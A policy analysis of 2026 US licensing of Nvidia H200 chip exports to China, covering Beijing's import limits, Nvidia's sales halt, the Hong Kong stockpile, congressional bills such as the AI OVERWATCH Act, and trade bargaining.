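The approvals for less familiar companies may be more troubling. New York Times reporters visited the Chinese addresses of two companies in the records, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies, and found empty premises and nobody who had heard of either, according to a summary in iDNES.cz's *USA povolily téměř 880 tisíc čipů pro Čínu*. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reported that BIS had cleared two such companies to buy, and that the investigation tied them to sanctioned suppliers of China's military. The rule requires a seller to describe the buyer's physical security, and it is hard to see how anyone checked this for a company with empty premises.

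In April 2026 Nvidia also applied to send more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, which the New York Times linked to Megaspeed. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list ten months earlier. Nvidia says it has never supplied New Century Lettall and never will, and that the US government approved all its shipments. The Commerce Department says it consults several agencies before granting licences.

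In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues used Chinese corporate filings to trace nearly 400 servers to three companies connected to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and her family. Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to sell to China. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold about 3,200 chips, a tiny number compared with the licensed total. Many of the filings date from before December 2025, while even the H200 was still banned, so these purchases are weak evidence of how well the new conditions work. But they give lawmakers a reason to doubt Nvidia's screening, which BIS relies on.

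BIS has so far not announced any tightening of H200 licensing in response to these cases. Buyer screening is the condition in the rule most likely to give officials grounds to refuse or revoke licences, because the evidence against particular buyers is already public.

### What Beijing has allowed in

China's government began discouraging purchases of US chips before the US allowed H200 exports to China. In July 2025, two weeks after the US government promised to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and few licensed chips were sold.

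They treated the H200 much the same way at first. Around the start of 2026 they asked some technology companies to pause their orders. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported alongside news of the BIS rule that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was saying China was "rejecting" the H200. By May about ten Chinese companies had US permission, but none had received a chip. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that exports had begun but were "very few". Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, also found that more buyers were getting licences but deliveries remained negligible.

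That summer the Chinese government began letting in small batches of H200s. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy limited numbers for training, while Chinese processors should have priority for inference, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips, according to the same report. ByteDance and Tencent were taking deliveries by August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the government decided on each import separately and required companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland.

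Most of these chips went to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted that Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the 600,000 chips that Reuters' sources say are in Hong Kong would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Small numbers of chips were also arriving through intermediaries.

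### Protection or bargaining?

Beijing may be restricting the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers. Its instructions to companies fit this explanation well. Officials allow the H200 for training, where domestic chips are furthest behind, and try to reserve inference for domestic suppliers, which can already serve part of that market. The sources in CNA's report also attribute the restrictions to worry about depending on US technology, which is understandable after the H20 ban of April 2025. A government with this motive would admit just enough H200s to keep its leading developers competitive, and fewer as Huawei's output grew.

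The other explanation is that Beijing is holding back approvals to gain leverage in trade talks. The H200 policy grew out of such talks, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) calls it a licensing agreement that the two governments negotiated. Because Beijing decides on imports case by case and has not published a ban, it can easily offer large purchases later in return for something else. Letting chips pile up in Hong Kong would serve the same purpose, since Beijing could release them within days. But this evidence is circumstantial, and none of the sources in these reports says that officials are holding the chips back for the talks, while several describe a concern about dependence.

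ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders don't fit either explanation neatly. A government determined to reserve inference for Chinese chips would presumably block these cards too, and China still might, since the orders don't mean it has approved the imports. If it does let the cards in, protecting Chinese chipmakers would look like a weaker motive, or at least one the government sets aside when the shortage is bad enough.

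The two motives can coexist, and the difference matters mainly for forecasting imports. If Beijing is protecting its chipmakers, imports should stay small for as long as domestic supply is growing, whatever Washington offers. If it is bargaining, a trade deal could bring in several hundred thousand chips at once. The 2026 record points more to protection, because Beijing has limited imports by type of use and kept them to small batches through months of trade diplomacy. A single large release after a summit would change that assessment.

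### Nvidia's sales and its halt

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, the first substantial sales under the new policy. That was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to Eastland and Ford, up from less than 1 per cent in the previous quarter. If the chips entered the United States at roughly their sale price, the tariff on them would have been about $600 million.

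Colette Kress disclosed these sales on 17 November, when she announced the halt. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no licensed Hopper sales, and she did not say whether the halt was permanent. It has plausible explanations, since Nvidia was in the middle of the scandal over Jensen Huang, Congress was investigating its exports, and Beijing was still refusing large imports. The sales brought in only about 2.2% of data-centre revenue, so stopping them reduced the company's exposure at little cost.

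Jensen Huang's return on 23 November has not visibly changed this. Nvidia had announced no new shipments by the start of December. In an opening statement for his closed-door interview with lawmakers on 1 December, Huang repeated his opposition to banning sales of advanced chips to China, but added that this "does not mean every sale should be permitted". That position would allow him either to restart the sales once the investigations are over or to give them up.

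AMD has not announced a halt. It holds approvals for at least 225,000 chips, though the committee's records listed its large orders as "not shipped" too.

### The Hong Kong stockpile and the sales figures

The reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are difficult to reconcile with $2.4 billion of sales. If an eight-chip server in China cost about $300,000 one year before the October price, each chip accounted for at most $37,500. Nvidia's own price was presumably lower, because a server contains other parts and the dealer takes a margin. At $25,000 to $37,500 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 to 96,000 H200s. That fits fairly well with the report that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

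But 600,000 chips at the same prices would have cost between $15 billion and $22.5 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China over two quarters were at most about $3.5 billion, using the upper limit for the earlier quarter's share. For those sales to account for the whole stockpile, Nvidia would have had to sell each chip for less than $6,000.

Nvidia or its partners might still own the chips, in which case Nvidia would not have recorded a sale. Someone would then have paid the 25 per cent tariff, totalling several billion dollars, on chips that no buyer could take. Nvidia might instead have sold them to server makers outside China and counted the revenue elsewhere, although Kress's figure was supposed to cover licensed sales to China. Some of the chips could also have reached Hong Kong without a licence.

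The licences leave little room for such a stockpile. AMD accounts for at least 225,000 of the chips approved by May, so Nvidia can have had permission for at most about 655,000. Kessler called exports minimal in mid-July, so to have 600,000 chips in Hong Kong by early November, Nvidia would have needed to ship more than nine tenths of its approved total in under four months. His remark should have covered shipments to Hong Kong, which BIS has treated as part of China for export licensing since 2020. Any approvals after May would lower the required share a little.

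The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. A large stock of H200s in Hong Kong is believable, given reports since August that Beijing was making companies keep their chips there. But the number may well be too high, and it is safer not to base an estimate of future Chinese computing power on it.

### How access could close without a US reversal

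Of all the steps after the licence, Beijing's import approval has the largest effect. Even if Nvidia resumed shipping tomorrow, an import limit of 200,000 would keep out more than three quarters of the chips the US had approved by May, and US law cannot change that. If Chinese companies already own the chips in Hong Kong, Beijing could also multiply the number delivered while Nvidia's halt continued, provided BIS did not change the licences. BIS licences normally last four years, so one issued in spring 2026 could still be valid in early 2030 unless BIS or Congress revokes it.

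Nvidia's halt matters less for now because AMD could supply a comparable chip. Over several years, though, the sellers may matter more than either government. Hopper is two generations behind Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest line, and Nvidia has little reason to keep ordering old chips from TSMC for a market that takes a few tens of thousands in a good quarter. Once a company stops making a chip, export licences for it can cover only the remaining stock.

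A successor to the H200 might not qualify. The ceiling would allow a chip about a third faster than the H200, but the summary of the January rule limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The regulatory text does not repeat that limit, and BIS could probably decide either way. If BIS applies the limit, legal access will in practice end once Nvidia and AMD retire the chips that were on the market in January 2026. That could easily happen before the end of 2030, even if no one in Washington or Beijing decides to end the trade.

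## What Congress's bills would do to H200 sales

By 4 December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on H200 sales, but its leaders had agreed to include one in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, for fiscal year 2027. The negotiators had not yet released their text. The earlier public versions would all let BIS keep licensing the H200 once it had reported to Congress, although the strictest would first cancel every existing licence. These versions would place tighter restrictions on any chip that might replace the H200.

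### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 the Senate tried to limit chip sales to China through the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. The act would have required chipmakers to certify, when applying to export advanced chips to China and certain other countries, that US customers had priority. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) also declared that US policy should be to deny licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. A declaration of policy binds BIS less than a prohibition does, so the certification would probably have mattered more in practice.

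The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act on 9 October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence bill, the NDAA, according to Mondaq. A group of lawmakers then merges the House and Senate versions, and can drop a provision without a public vote. They dropped the GAIN AI Act this way, amid opposition from the White House, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States at the time, but told Banks he did not recall saying so, Eastland reports.

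The January rule's conditions protecting US customers keep part of the GAIN AI Act's idea, and Banks now claims that the rule adopted the act's core principles. That seems fair, but BIS can rewrite a licence condition within days and choose how strictly to apply it. It would have had less freedom under a statute.

In December 2025 Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced a more direct bill, the SAFE Chips Act, which would have kept the existing restrictions in place for more than two years. Those restrictions still made approval of an H200 licence very unlikely, so the bill would presumably have blocked the sales that Trump announced that month. Instead, the bill that advanced gave Congress a right to review the sales.

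### The AI OVERWATCH Act in the House

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act less than two weeks after Trump's announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared it to Congress's oversight of arms sales. The committee passed a revised version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the text Mast offered in June for the House defence bill, which matches Khawam's description of the revised version on all the main clauses.

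**Which chips the bill covers.** The bill would cover a chip if it is already on the US control list for advanced chips, has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or has memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. Lower TPP limits apply to chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. The H200 easily exceeds the TPP and memory thresholds. Khawam thinks the H20 falls below the computing limits but might be covered because of its memory bandwidth. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt, so whether the bill would cover the RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered depends partly on how Nvidia markets them.

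The licence requirement would apply to buyers located or headquartered in China, and to any company whose ultimate parent is based there. Sales to a data centre that Alibaba owns in Malaysia would therefore need a licence. BIS could not meet the requirement with a general licence covering many sales.

**Notification and review.** BIS would have to send two congressional committees a copy of each application and proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. This would rise to 60 days for anything submitted between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes its summer break. During the 30 days, Congress could pass a joint resolution prohibiting the sale.

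BIS would also have to make several certifications with each licence, and these might restrict sales more than the waiting period. Officials would have to certify that the US government has no information indicating that the buyer has supported, supports or will support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It is hard to see how they could certify this for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list. Officials would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the US lead over China in total installed computing power. Read literally, this would rule out almost any large sale, because every chip installed in China narrows that lead slightly.

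The effect of this would depend on who signs the new certifications. An administration that wanted the sales could interpret the requirements as generously as BIS seems to have interpreted the January rule's condition on US supply. But its own officials would then have to answer to Congress for what they certified, whereas the seller currently makes most such statements.

**Denial for stronger chips.** BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same ceiling as in the January rule. The bill contains no waiver, even for emergencies. Congress's oversight of arms sales includes an emergency waiver, but Khawam argues that omitting one from the bill is defensible because no plausible emergency would require sending advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

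**Denial for new chips under the ceiling.** BIS would also have to refuse licences for any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The drafters wanted to prevent a repeat of the H20. This may be the most important clause in Mast's bill for the period to 2030. BIS could still license the H200, but Nvidia could not replace it with a modern chip of the same speed, a point the January rule leaves unclear. Sales at this level would end when the older chips ran out.

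The bill would cancel every licence for covered chips that BIS had issued before the bill became law. Companies could keep the chips they had already received, but those were probably only about a tenth of the number approved.

The clause could also affect the chips that have reportedly piled up in Hong Kong. The bill treats Hong Kong as part of China and requires a licence for transfers within the country, which in export law generally means a change of user or use. Alibaba could probably move chips it already owned from storage in Hong Kong to its own data centre in Shanghai without a new licence. If a dealer or server maker still owned the chips, it would need a new licence before handing them over.

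**BIS would have to freeze new licences.** It would refuse every application for H200-class chips within one business day of receipt, until 14 days after the administration had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The Commerce Department would write the strategy with four other agencies and in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. Among other things, the strategy would have to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, a question on which David Sacks's case for the sales depends heavily.

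Exporters would wait at least 44 days for a licence even if the strategy were ready on the day the bill became law, because they could not apply for the first 14 days and the review would take another 30. A wait of several months is more realistic. But Mast's text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that opposed the sales could block them for years by not submitting it.

A freeze like this would count as a reversal because no exporter could get a licence while it lasted. But it might end by the summer of 2027, in which case it would not affect whether H200 sales were legal at the end of 2030.

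BIS could not raise or lower the performance limits for 24 months after receiving the strategy. After that, it could change them if a majority of the reviewing agencies agreed, if it consulted Congress 30 days ahead and updated the strategy, and if the change would not harm national security. A strategy submitted in March 2027 would lock the limits until March 2029, two months after Trump leaves office, so he could not raise them unless Congress amended the law. BIS could still be stricter than Mast's bill requires, because the bill does not oblige it to approve any application.

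In the days before the committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill, and two of the posts contained the same typo. One argument was that Democrats could use the bill to allow sales to China that Trump wanted to stop. That is wrong, because the bill would let Congress block licences but not grant them. Sacks endorsed the accurate complaint that the bill would limit the president's authority.

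### What changed in the Senate

On 30 April 2026 Banks and Warren introduced a companion bill with two more senators from each party. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has the same performance limits, 30-day wait, cancellation of licences and freeze as Mast's text, but omits the clause on joint resolutions. The omission makes little practical difference because Congress can always pass a law to stop a sale. Under the Senate bill, BIS would have to wait 30 days and could then issue the licence.

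In July the senators got a version into the manager's amendment to the Senate defence bill, a joint package of changes from the committee's leaders. This version seems to have been much milder. Banks described it as writing into law the controls already in the January rule (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It extended the prohibition on the most advanced chips for 18 months. Before licensing "less advanced" chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine US supply, divert manufacturing capacity, break existing rules on users or give unauthorised parties remote access.

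These certifications are similar to the conditions in the January rule, and much easier to meet than a promise that a sale would not harm the US lead in computing power. If Banks's summary is complete, a Commerce Department that wanted to continue the sales could do so with more paperwork.

The summary does not mention cancelled licences or a freeze, but this is only weak evidence that existing licences would survive. Banks was advertising his success, so he might have been expected to mention the toughest parts if they were still in the bill. But FDD Action (2026), a group that backs the bill, also left both out when it summarised the April version, which contained them. Supporters may prefer to present the bill as confirming Trump's policy, and cancelling his administration's licences would contradict that.

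The table compares the versions. The last column relies on press reports, because the final text was still unreleased on 4 December.

| | House committee, January 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Senate defence bill, July 2026 | Final defence bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips | Licence possible after 30 days' notice; joint resolution can block it | Licence possible after 30 days' notice | Licence possible after certification to Congress | No ban reported |
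| Chips above the ceiling | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse, for 18 months | Ban for "at least 18 months", or permanent |
| New chips near the H200's level | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse | Unclear | Unclear |
| Existing licences | End at once | End at once | Summary silent | Unclear |
| New licences before the strategy | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse | Summary silent | Unclear |

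### Eighteen months or permanent?

Reports differ on how long the final version would ban stronger chips. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that the updated bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. Three days later, Eastland reported that it aimed to block Blackwell-level chips for at least 18 months.

They may be describing the same kind of clause. The House text sets no end date for the duty to refuse licences but lets BIS change the performance limits after 24 months, so a reader could reasonably call it either a permanent ban or a two-year ban. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said that the Senate version had shortened the ban "from two years to 18 months", which suggests that its reporter was counting the time before BIS could change the limits. Eastland's "at least" would also fit this reading. Alternatively,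 the negotiators may have made the ban permanent in one November draft and then changed their minds.

Whether the ban expires or can be loosened after 18 months affects what China can buy in 2029 and 2030. If it expires then, or BIS regains the power to change the limits, Trump could permit stronger chips while still in office. If the law passes in December 2026 and the 18 months start immediately, they would end in June 2028. If they start only when Congress receives the strategy, they would end later in 2028 or in 2029. A ban with no way to adjust the limits would also bind Trump's successor unless Congress changed the law.

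Neither report says the final bill bans the H200. Eastland notes that the three chip-control bills "underwent minimal changes" when negotiators merged the two defence bills, and describes the H200 only as a chip the administration already allows. The Senate's July version, with some additions on remote access, is therefore the best guide to the final bill. On that basis, H200 sales would most likely remain legal, subject to certification. It is much less certain that existing licences would survive, though the final text could settle this.

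### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

Either of the other two bills in the package could affect how many H200s reach Chinese data centres, though neither changes whether BIS may license the chips for China.

The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. A version that its House sponsors offered as an amendment in August 2025 gave the Commerce Department a year to require a means of verifying a chip's location before export (House Rules Committee, 2025). The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* from June 2026 is more cautious and starts with an assessment of which mechanisms would work. According to Eastland, the final version directs the department to require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips.

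Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. That is harder for Nvidia to argue now that it requires some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking software. Beijing may object more strongly, because a tracking requirement in US law would make its earlier security complaints about the H20 more credible and give Chinese officials a better argument for keeping out the H200. The requirement is aimed at smuggling, but it could therefore reduce legal imports too.

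The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling certain chipmaking machines to China. US officials would negotiate with those governments first, and the administration would then have to apply US controls to the foreign companies anyway. The final version is less strict on repairs than earlier ones. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, would need US permission to service restricted equipment in China but would not be banned outright from doing so.

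If the act worked, China would make fewer advanced chips than it otherwise would and would have more use for imported ones, even old ones. The act would take years to have much effect, because Chinese factories could keep using the tools they already had. By the end of 2030, it might therefore make the H200 more valuable to Chinese buyers while the AI OVERWATCH Act restricted the supply.

### From committee to the president's desk

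The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its defence bill, S. 4784, to the full Senate on 15 June 2026 (Bill Sponsor, 2026). A month later, Democrats voted against starting debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, not chip policy. The House had passed its own bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version.

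In late September Nvidia and AMD were urging the administration to get the chip provisions out of the defence bill, according to a Politico report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Their main target was the AI OVERWATCH Act. Like Sacks, they argued that broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster. The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act.

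The outlook for H200 sales became much less promising after the scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang began. On 9 November Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he would work to keep the export controls in the final defense bill, and sponsors from both parties cited Nvidia's troubles as a reason to pass them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, also supported adding chip restrictions.

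Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls in the Senate, was the last lawmaker who had to agree. He approved all three bills on Thursday 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing where senators questioned Huang. Eastland's sources expected the negotiators to release the full defence bill within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it.

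The votes are the smaller obstacle, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. To stop the chip provisions, members who dislike them would have to vote against the whole bill or persuade their leaders to reopen the agreement.

Trump's position is less clear. By 11 November his administration had not endorsed the bills, but it had discussed them with lawmakers and been closely involved in drafting them. The White House added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act against Chinese use of US chips in foreign data centres, which BIS also restricted in November, and officials gave technical comments on the MATCH Act. Trump has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. He therefore has little reason to oppose a ban on those chips, but more reason to resist a clause cancelling licences that his own Commerce Department granted.

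The White House usually makes its last objections while negotiators merge the two bills, and this time the chip provisions got through that stage. The administration either did not object very strongly or objected and lost, and both would be a change from 2025.

To stop the provisions now, Trump would have to veto the whole defence bill. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over other issues, and both chambers overrode him within ten days. He could have a slightly easier option if this bill reached him after about 22 December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, before his time to sign would run out, so he could block the bill by not signing it because there would be no Congress to receive a veto.

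Congress has used this route before to take back control of exports to China. The defence bill for fiscal year 1999 classified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concern that China was acquiring US technology. That bill overturned an executive decision to loosen controls, whereas Banks's July version would accept the loosening and put conditions on it.

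### Could Congress block a sale?

If the final law includes the House's review procedure, and BIS notifies Congress that it intends to license 75,000 H200s for a Chinese company, Congress can stop the sale with a joint resolution. But the resolution needs the president's signature, like any other law. A 1983 Supreme Court decision bars Congress from overturning executive decisions by a vote that bypasses him. The president will presumably veto the resolution, since his own administration has just approved the licence.

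Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so the president needs only 34 senators to save the sale. Even with the majorities they won in November, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. The committee's 42-to-2 vote in January shows that many Republicans want oversight of chip sales, but voting to override their own president on a particular licence would be much harder for them.

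The deadline makes blocking a licence even harder. Mast's text forbids the licence only if Congress enacts the resolution within 30 days of the notification. The president has ten days to consider a bill, not counting Sundays, or 11 to 12 calendar days. If both chambers passed the resolution by day 15, which would be very fast, he could veto it on day 26 or 27. Congress would then have about three days to hold two override votes. The review clause also sets no deadline for either chamber to vote, so its leaders or a determined minority of senators could keep the resolution from reaching him in time.

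Each resolution would stop only one proposed sale, so Congress would need a separate one for every sale it opposed. If BIS approved all of the roughly 100 extra applications it expected each year, and the approvals were spread evenly, about eight licences would be under review on any given day. A seller whose sale was blocked could apply again for a different quantity.

Mast copied the procedure for major arms sales, under which the president has had to notify Congress since 1976, usually 30 days ahead. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval in that time, none of which ultimately stopped a sale. Many of the sponsors surely knew that they would lose and wanted to make a point, so this record tells us little about a resolution with serious support. But a serious one would still face the same two-thirds requirement.

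### How notification can change a sale before the vote

The usual reply is that counting resolutions misses most of the arms-sales procedure's effects. The State Department normally shares a planned sale with the relevant committees in confidence, typically for 20 to 40 days, before it formally notifies Congress. Committee staff ask who will use the weapons and why they need them. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally won't proceed until they have resolved the objection. Officials can then reduce the sale, add conditions or quietly abandon it, none of which would appear in a count of resolutions.

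Even a failed resolution can change a sale. In 1986 both chambers voted to block a package of missiles for Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan removed the portable Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution. The Senate came one vote short of overriding him, so the sale of the remaining missiles went ahead.

Khawam doubts that chip exports would work the same way. The informal system for arms depends on both branches wanting to avoid a public fight, and the law does not require the department to respect a committee's objection. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a committee's objection. Mast's bill doesn't create an informal stage, and it is meant to restrain an administration that favours the sales.

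Notification could still have some effect without cooperation, because Congress would learn who was buying while it could still act. With 30 days' notice, committee staff could have discovered the empty premises of Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix before BIS issued a licence. They would have to keep most of the application confidential, but the House text allows a joint resolution to state the quantity and the buyer. A single member could therefore publicly name a questionable buyer by introducing a resolution, even one with no chance of passing.

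It is unclear how much the publicity would bother BIS, since far greater publicity in November had not led the agency to announce any tightening of H200 licensing. Nvidia may be more sensitive to publicity, as it halted legal sales during the scandal, though it gave no reason. Sellers might well decide not to apply for licenses to supply buyers whose names would cause trouble in Congress.

A review procedure would therefore most likely mean fewer licences for the most controversial companies and slower ones for everybody else. That could reduce deliveries considerably, because so many of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list. But it would do little to end legal access while a president wanted the sales to continue. A clause cancelling existing licences would have a much larger immediate effect than any review. So would a ban on new chips at the H200's level, once the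 H200 itself went out of production.

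## Chip access in US-China trade bargaining

As long as the president decides how freely BIS licenses the H200, he can offer China H200 sales in return for something else, or threaten to stop them. Whether this makes H200-level access more likely to last depends on what the Chinese government could do in response and how much it wants the chips.

### What each side can withhold

US officials can offer China more chip export licences, a higher performance ceiling or the suspension of an announced restriction. They can grant or withdraw any of these without a vote in Congress, although the defence bill may soon prohibit a higher ceiling.

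China's greatest leverage comes from minerals. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China imposed export controls on seven rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. China also produces about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite and 99 per cent of its primary gallium, which is used in power electronics, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Chinese officials can also delay purchases of soybeans and Boeing aircraft, or investigate American companies.

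Export licensing lets China restrict supplies without announcing it. When China lifted a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in November 2025, exporters still needed government approval, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* noted. US officials have complained repeatedly since then that magnets are arriving too slowly. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026 but sent only 9.6 per cent to the United States, the lowest US share on record, according to trade-journal figures cited in the investor portal article *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026). Chinese officials may be holding back licences, but some American buyers may also be changing suppliers because US defence contractors cannot use Chinese magnets from 1 January 2027.

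The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding that US officials will hold off on new technology restrictions while China keeps critical minerals flowing. If BIS drafted a new restriction, for example, trade officials might worry that China would hold up magnet shipments in response, and ask BIS to wait until after the next summit. In 2026 a summit was nearly always coming up, since Trump and Xi met three times by November and planned a fourth meeting for December. Chinese officials have a similar reason to delay their own restrictions. Policy then stays roughly where it was when the understanding began, even if nobody carries out a threat.

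Trump seemed to reason this way on 16 November 2026, when reporters asked how hard he would press China. He said it was unwise to insult the country just before arriving there, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a Head Topics digest of press reports. The digest also says he had put off tougher chip limits. But BIS filed its remote-access rule the same day, so the understanding doesn't stop every restriction.

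### From the H20 to the Busan truce

When the administration promised in July 2025 to license the H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the licences were part of the trade deal over rare-earth magnets. But Chinese officials then told companies to avoid the H20, so if the US offered the chip in exchange for magnets, China made little use of it. Given Nvidia's lobbying and David Sacks's support for the sales, the administration may have already wanted to allow them and presented them as a concession.

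The affiliates rule of September 2025 is a better test of China's leverage. BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Ten days later, on 9 October, China's Commerce Ministry announced six sets of controls on rare earths, battery materials and other goods. A ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the affiliates rule, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025).

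The ministry copied several features of US export law. Some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. Companies at least half owned by firms on China's blacklists would normally be refused licences. The ministry also signalled closer checks on exports connected to advanced chips and AI with possible military uses.

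Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend both sets of measures for a year. China's controls on foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December, so the threat of them had created much of the pressure on the United States.

Chips came up in Busan. Trump said Nvidia would talk to China about chip exports but that the leaders had not discussed the most advanced systems, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. The Chinese ministry's account of the agreement covered the affiliates rule, port fees, fentanyl, farm trade and TikTok, but not Nvidia's products. Less than six weeks later, Trump announced the H200 sales. The timing is consistent with the sales being a concession made for the truce, but Nvidia's months of lobbying could also explain them. The affiliates rule is much stronger evidence that Chinese pressure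 can undo a US restriction.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments created a Board of Trade to manage commercial disputes, and China promised to buy Boeing aircraft. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists no agreement on chip sales among the results of that meeting or the September one. No licensed H200 had reached a Chinese buyer by the May visit, so Trump had reason to raise the subject there. Beijing began admitting small batches of H200s that summer, though there is no public evidence that the visit led to this.

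US officials were meanwhile trying to close what they called regulatory loopholes in chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry objected in early June but did not threaten countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In July, Chinese officials denounced the chip-control bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

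China retaliated in August, after the Federal Communications Commission (the US telecoms regulator) and the Department of Homeland Security imposed restrictions on Chinese firms. It tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, blacklisted six US organisations and opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. These measures did not include rare earths. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) quotes the ministry calling the response restrained.

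When Xi came to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce would be extended from 10 November to 10 January 2027. He said China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The two governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and reached a deal on Chinese imports of US coal for 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). They planned a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Less than two months later, BIS restricted remote access.

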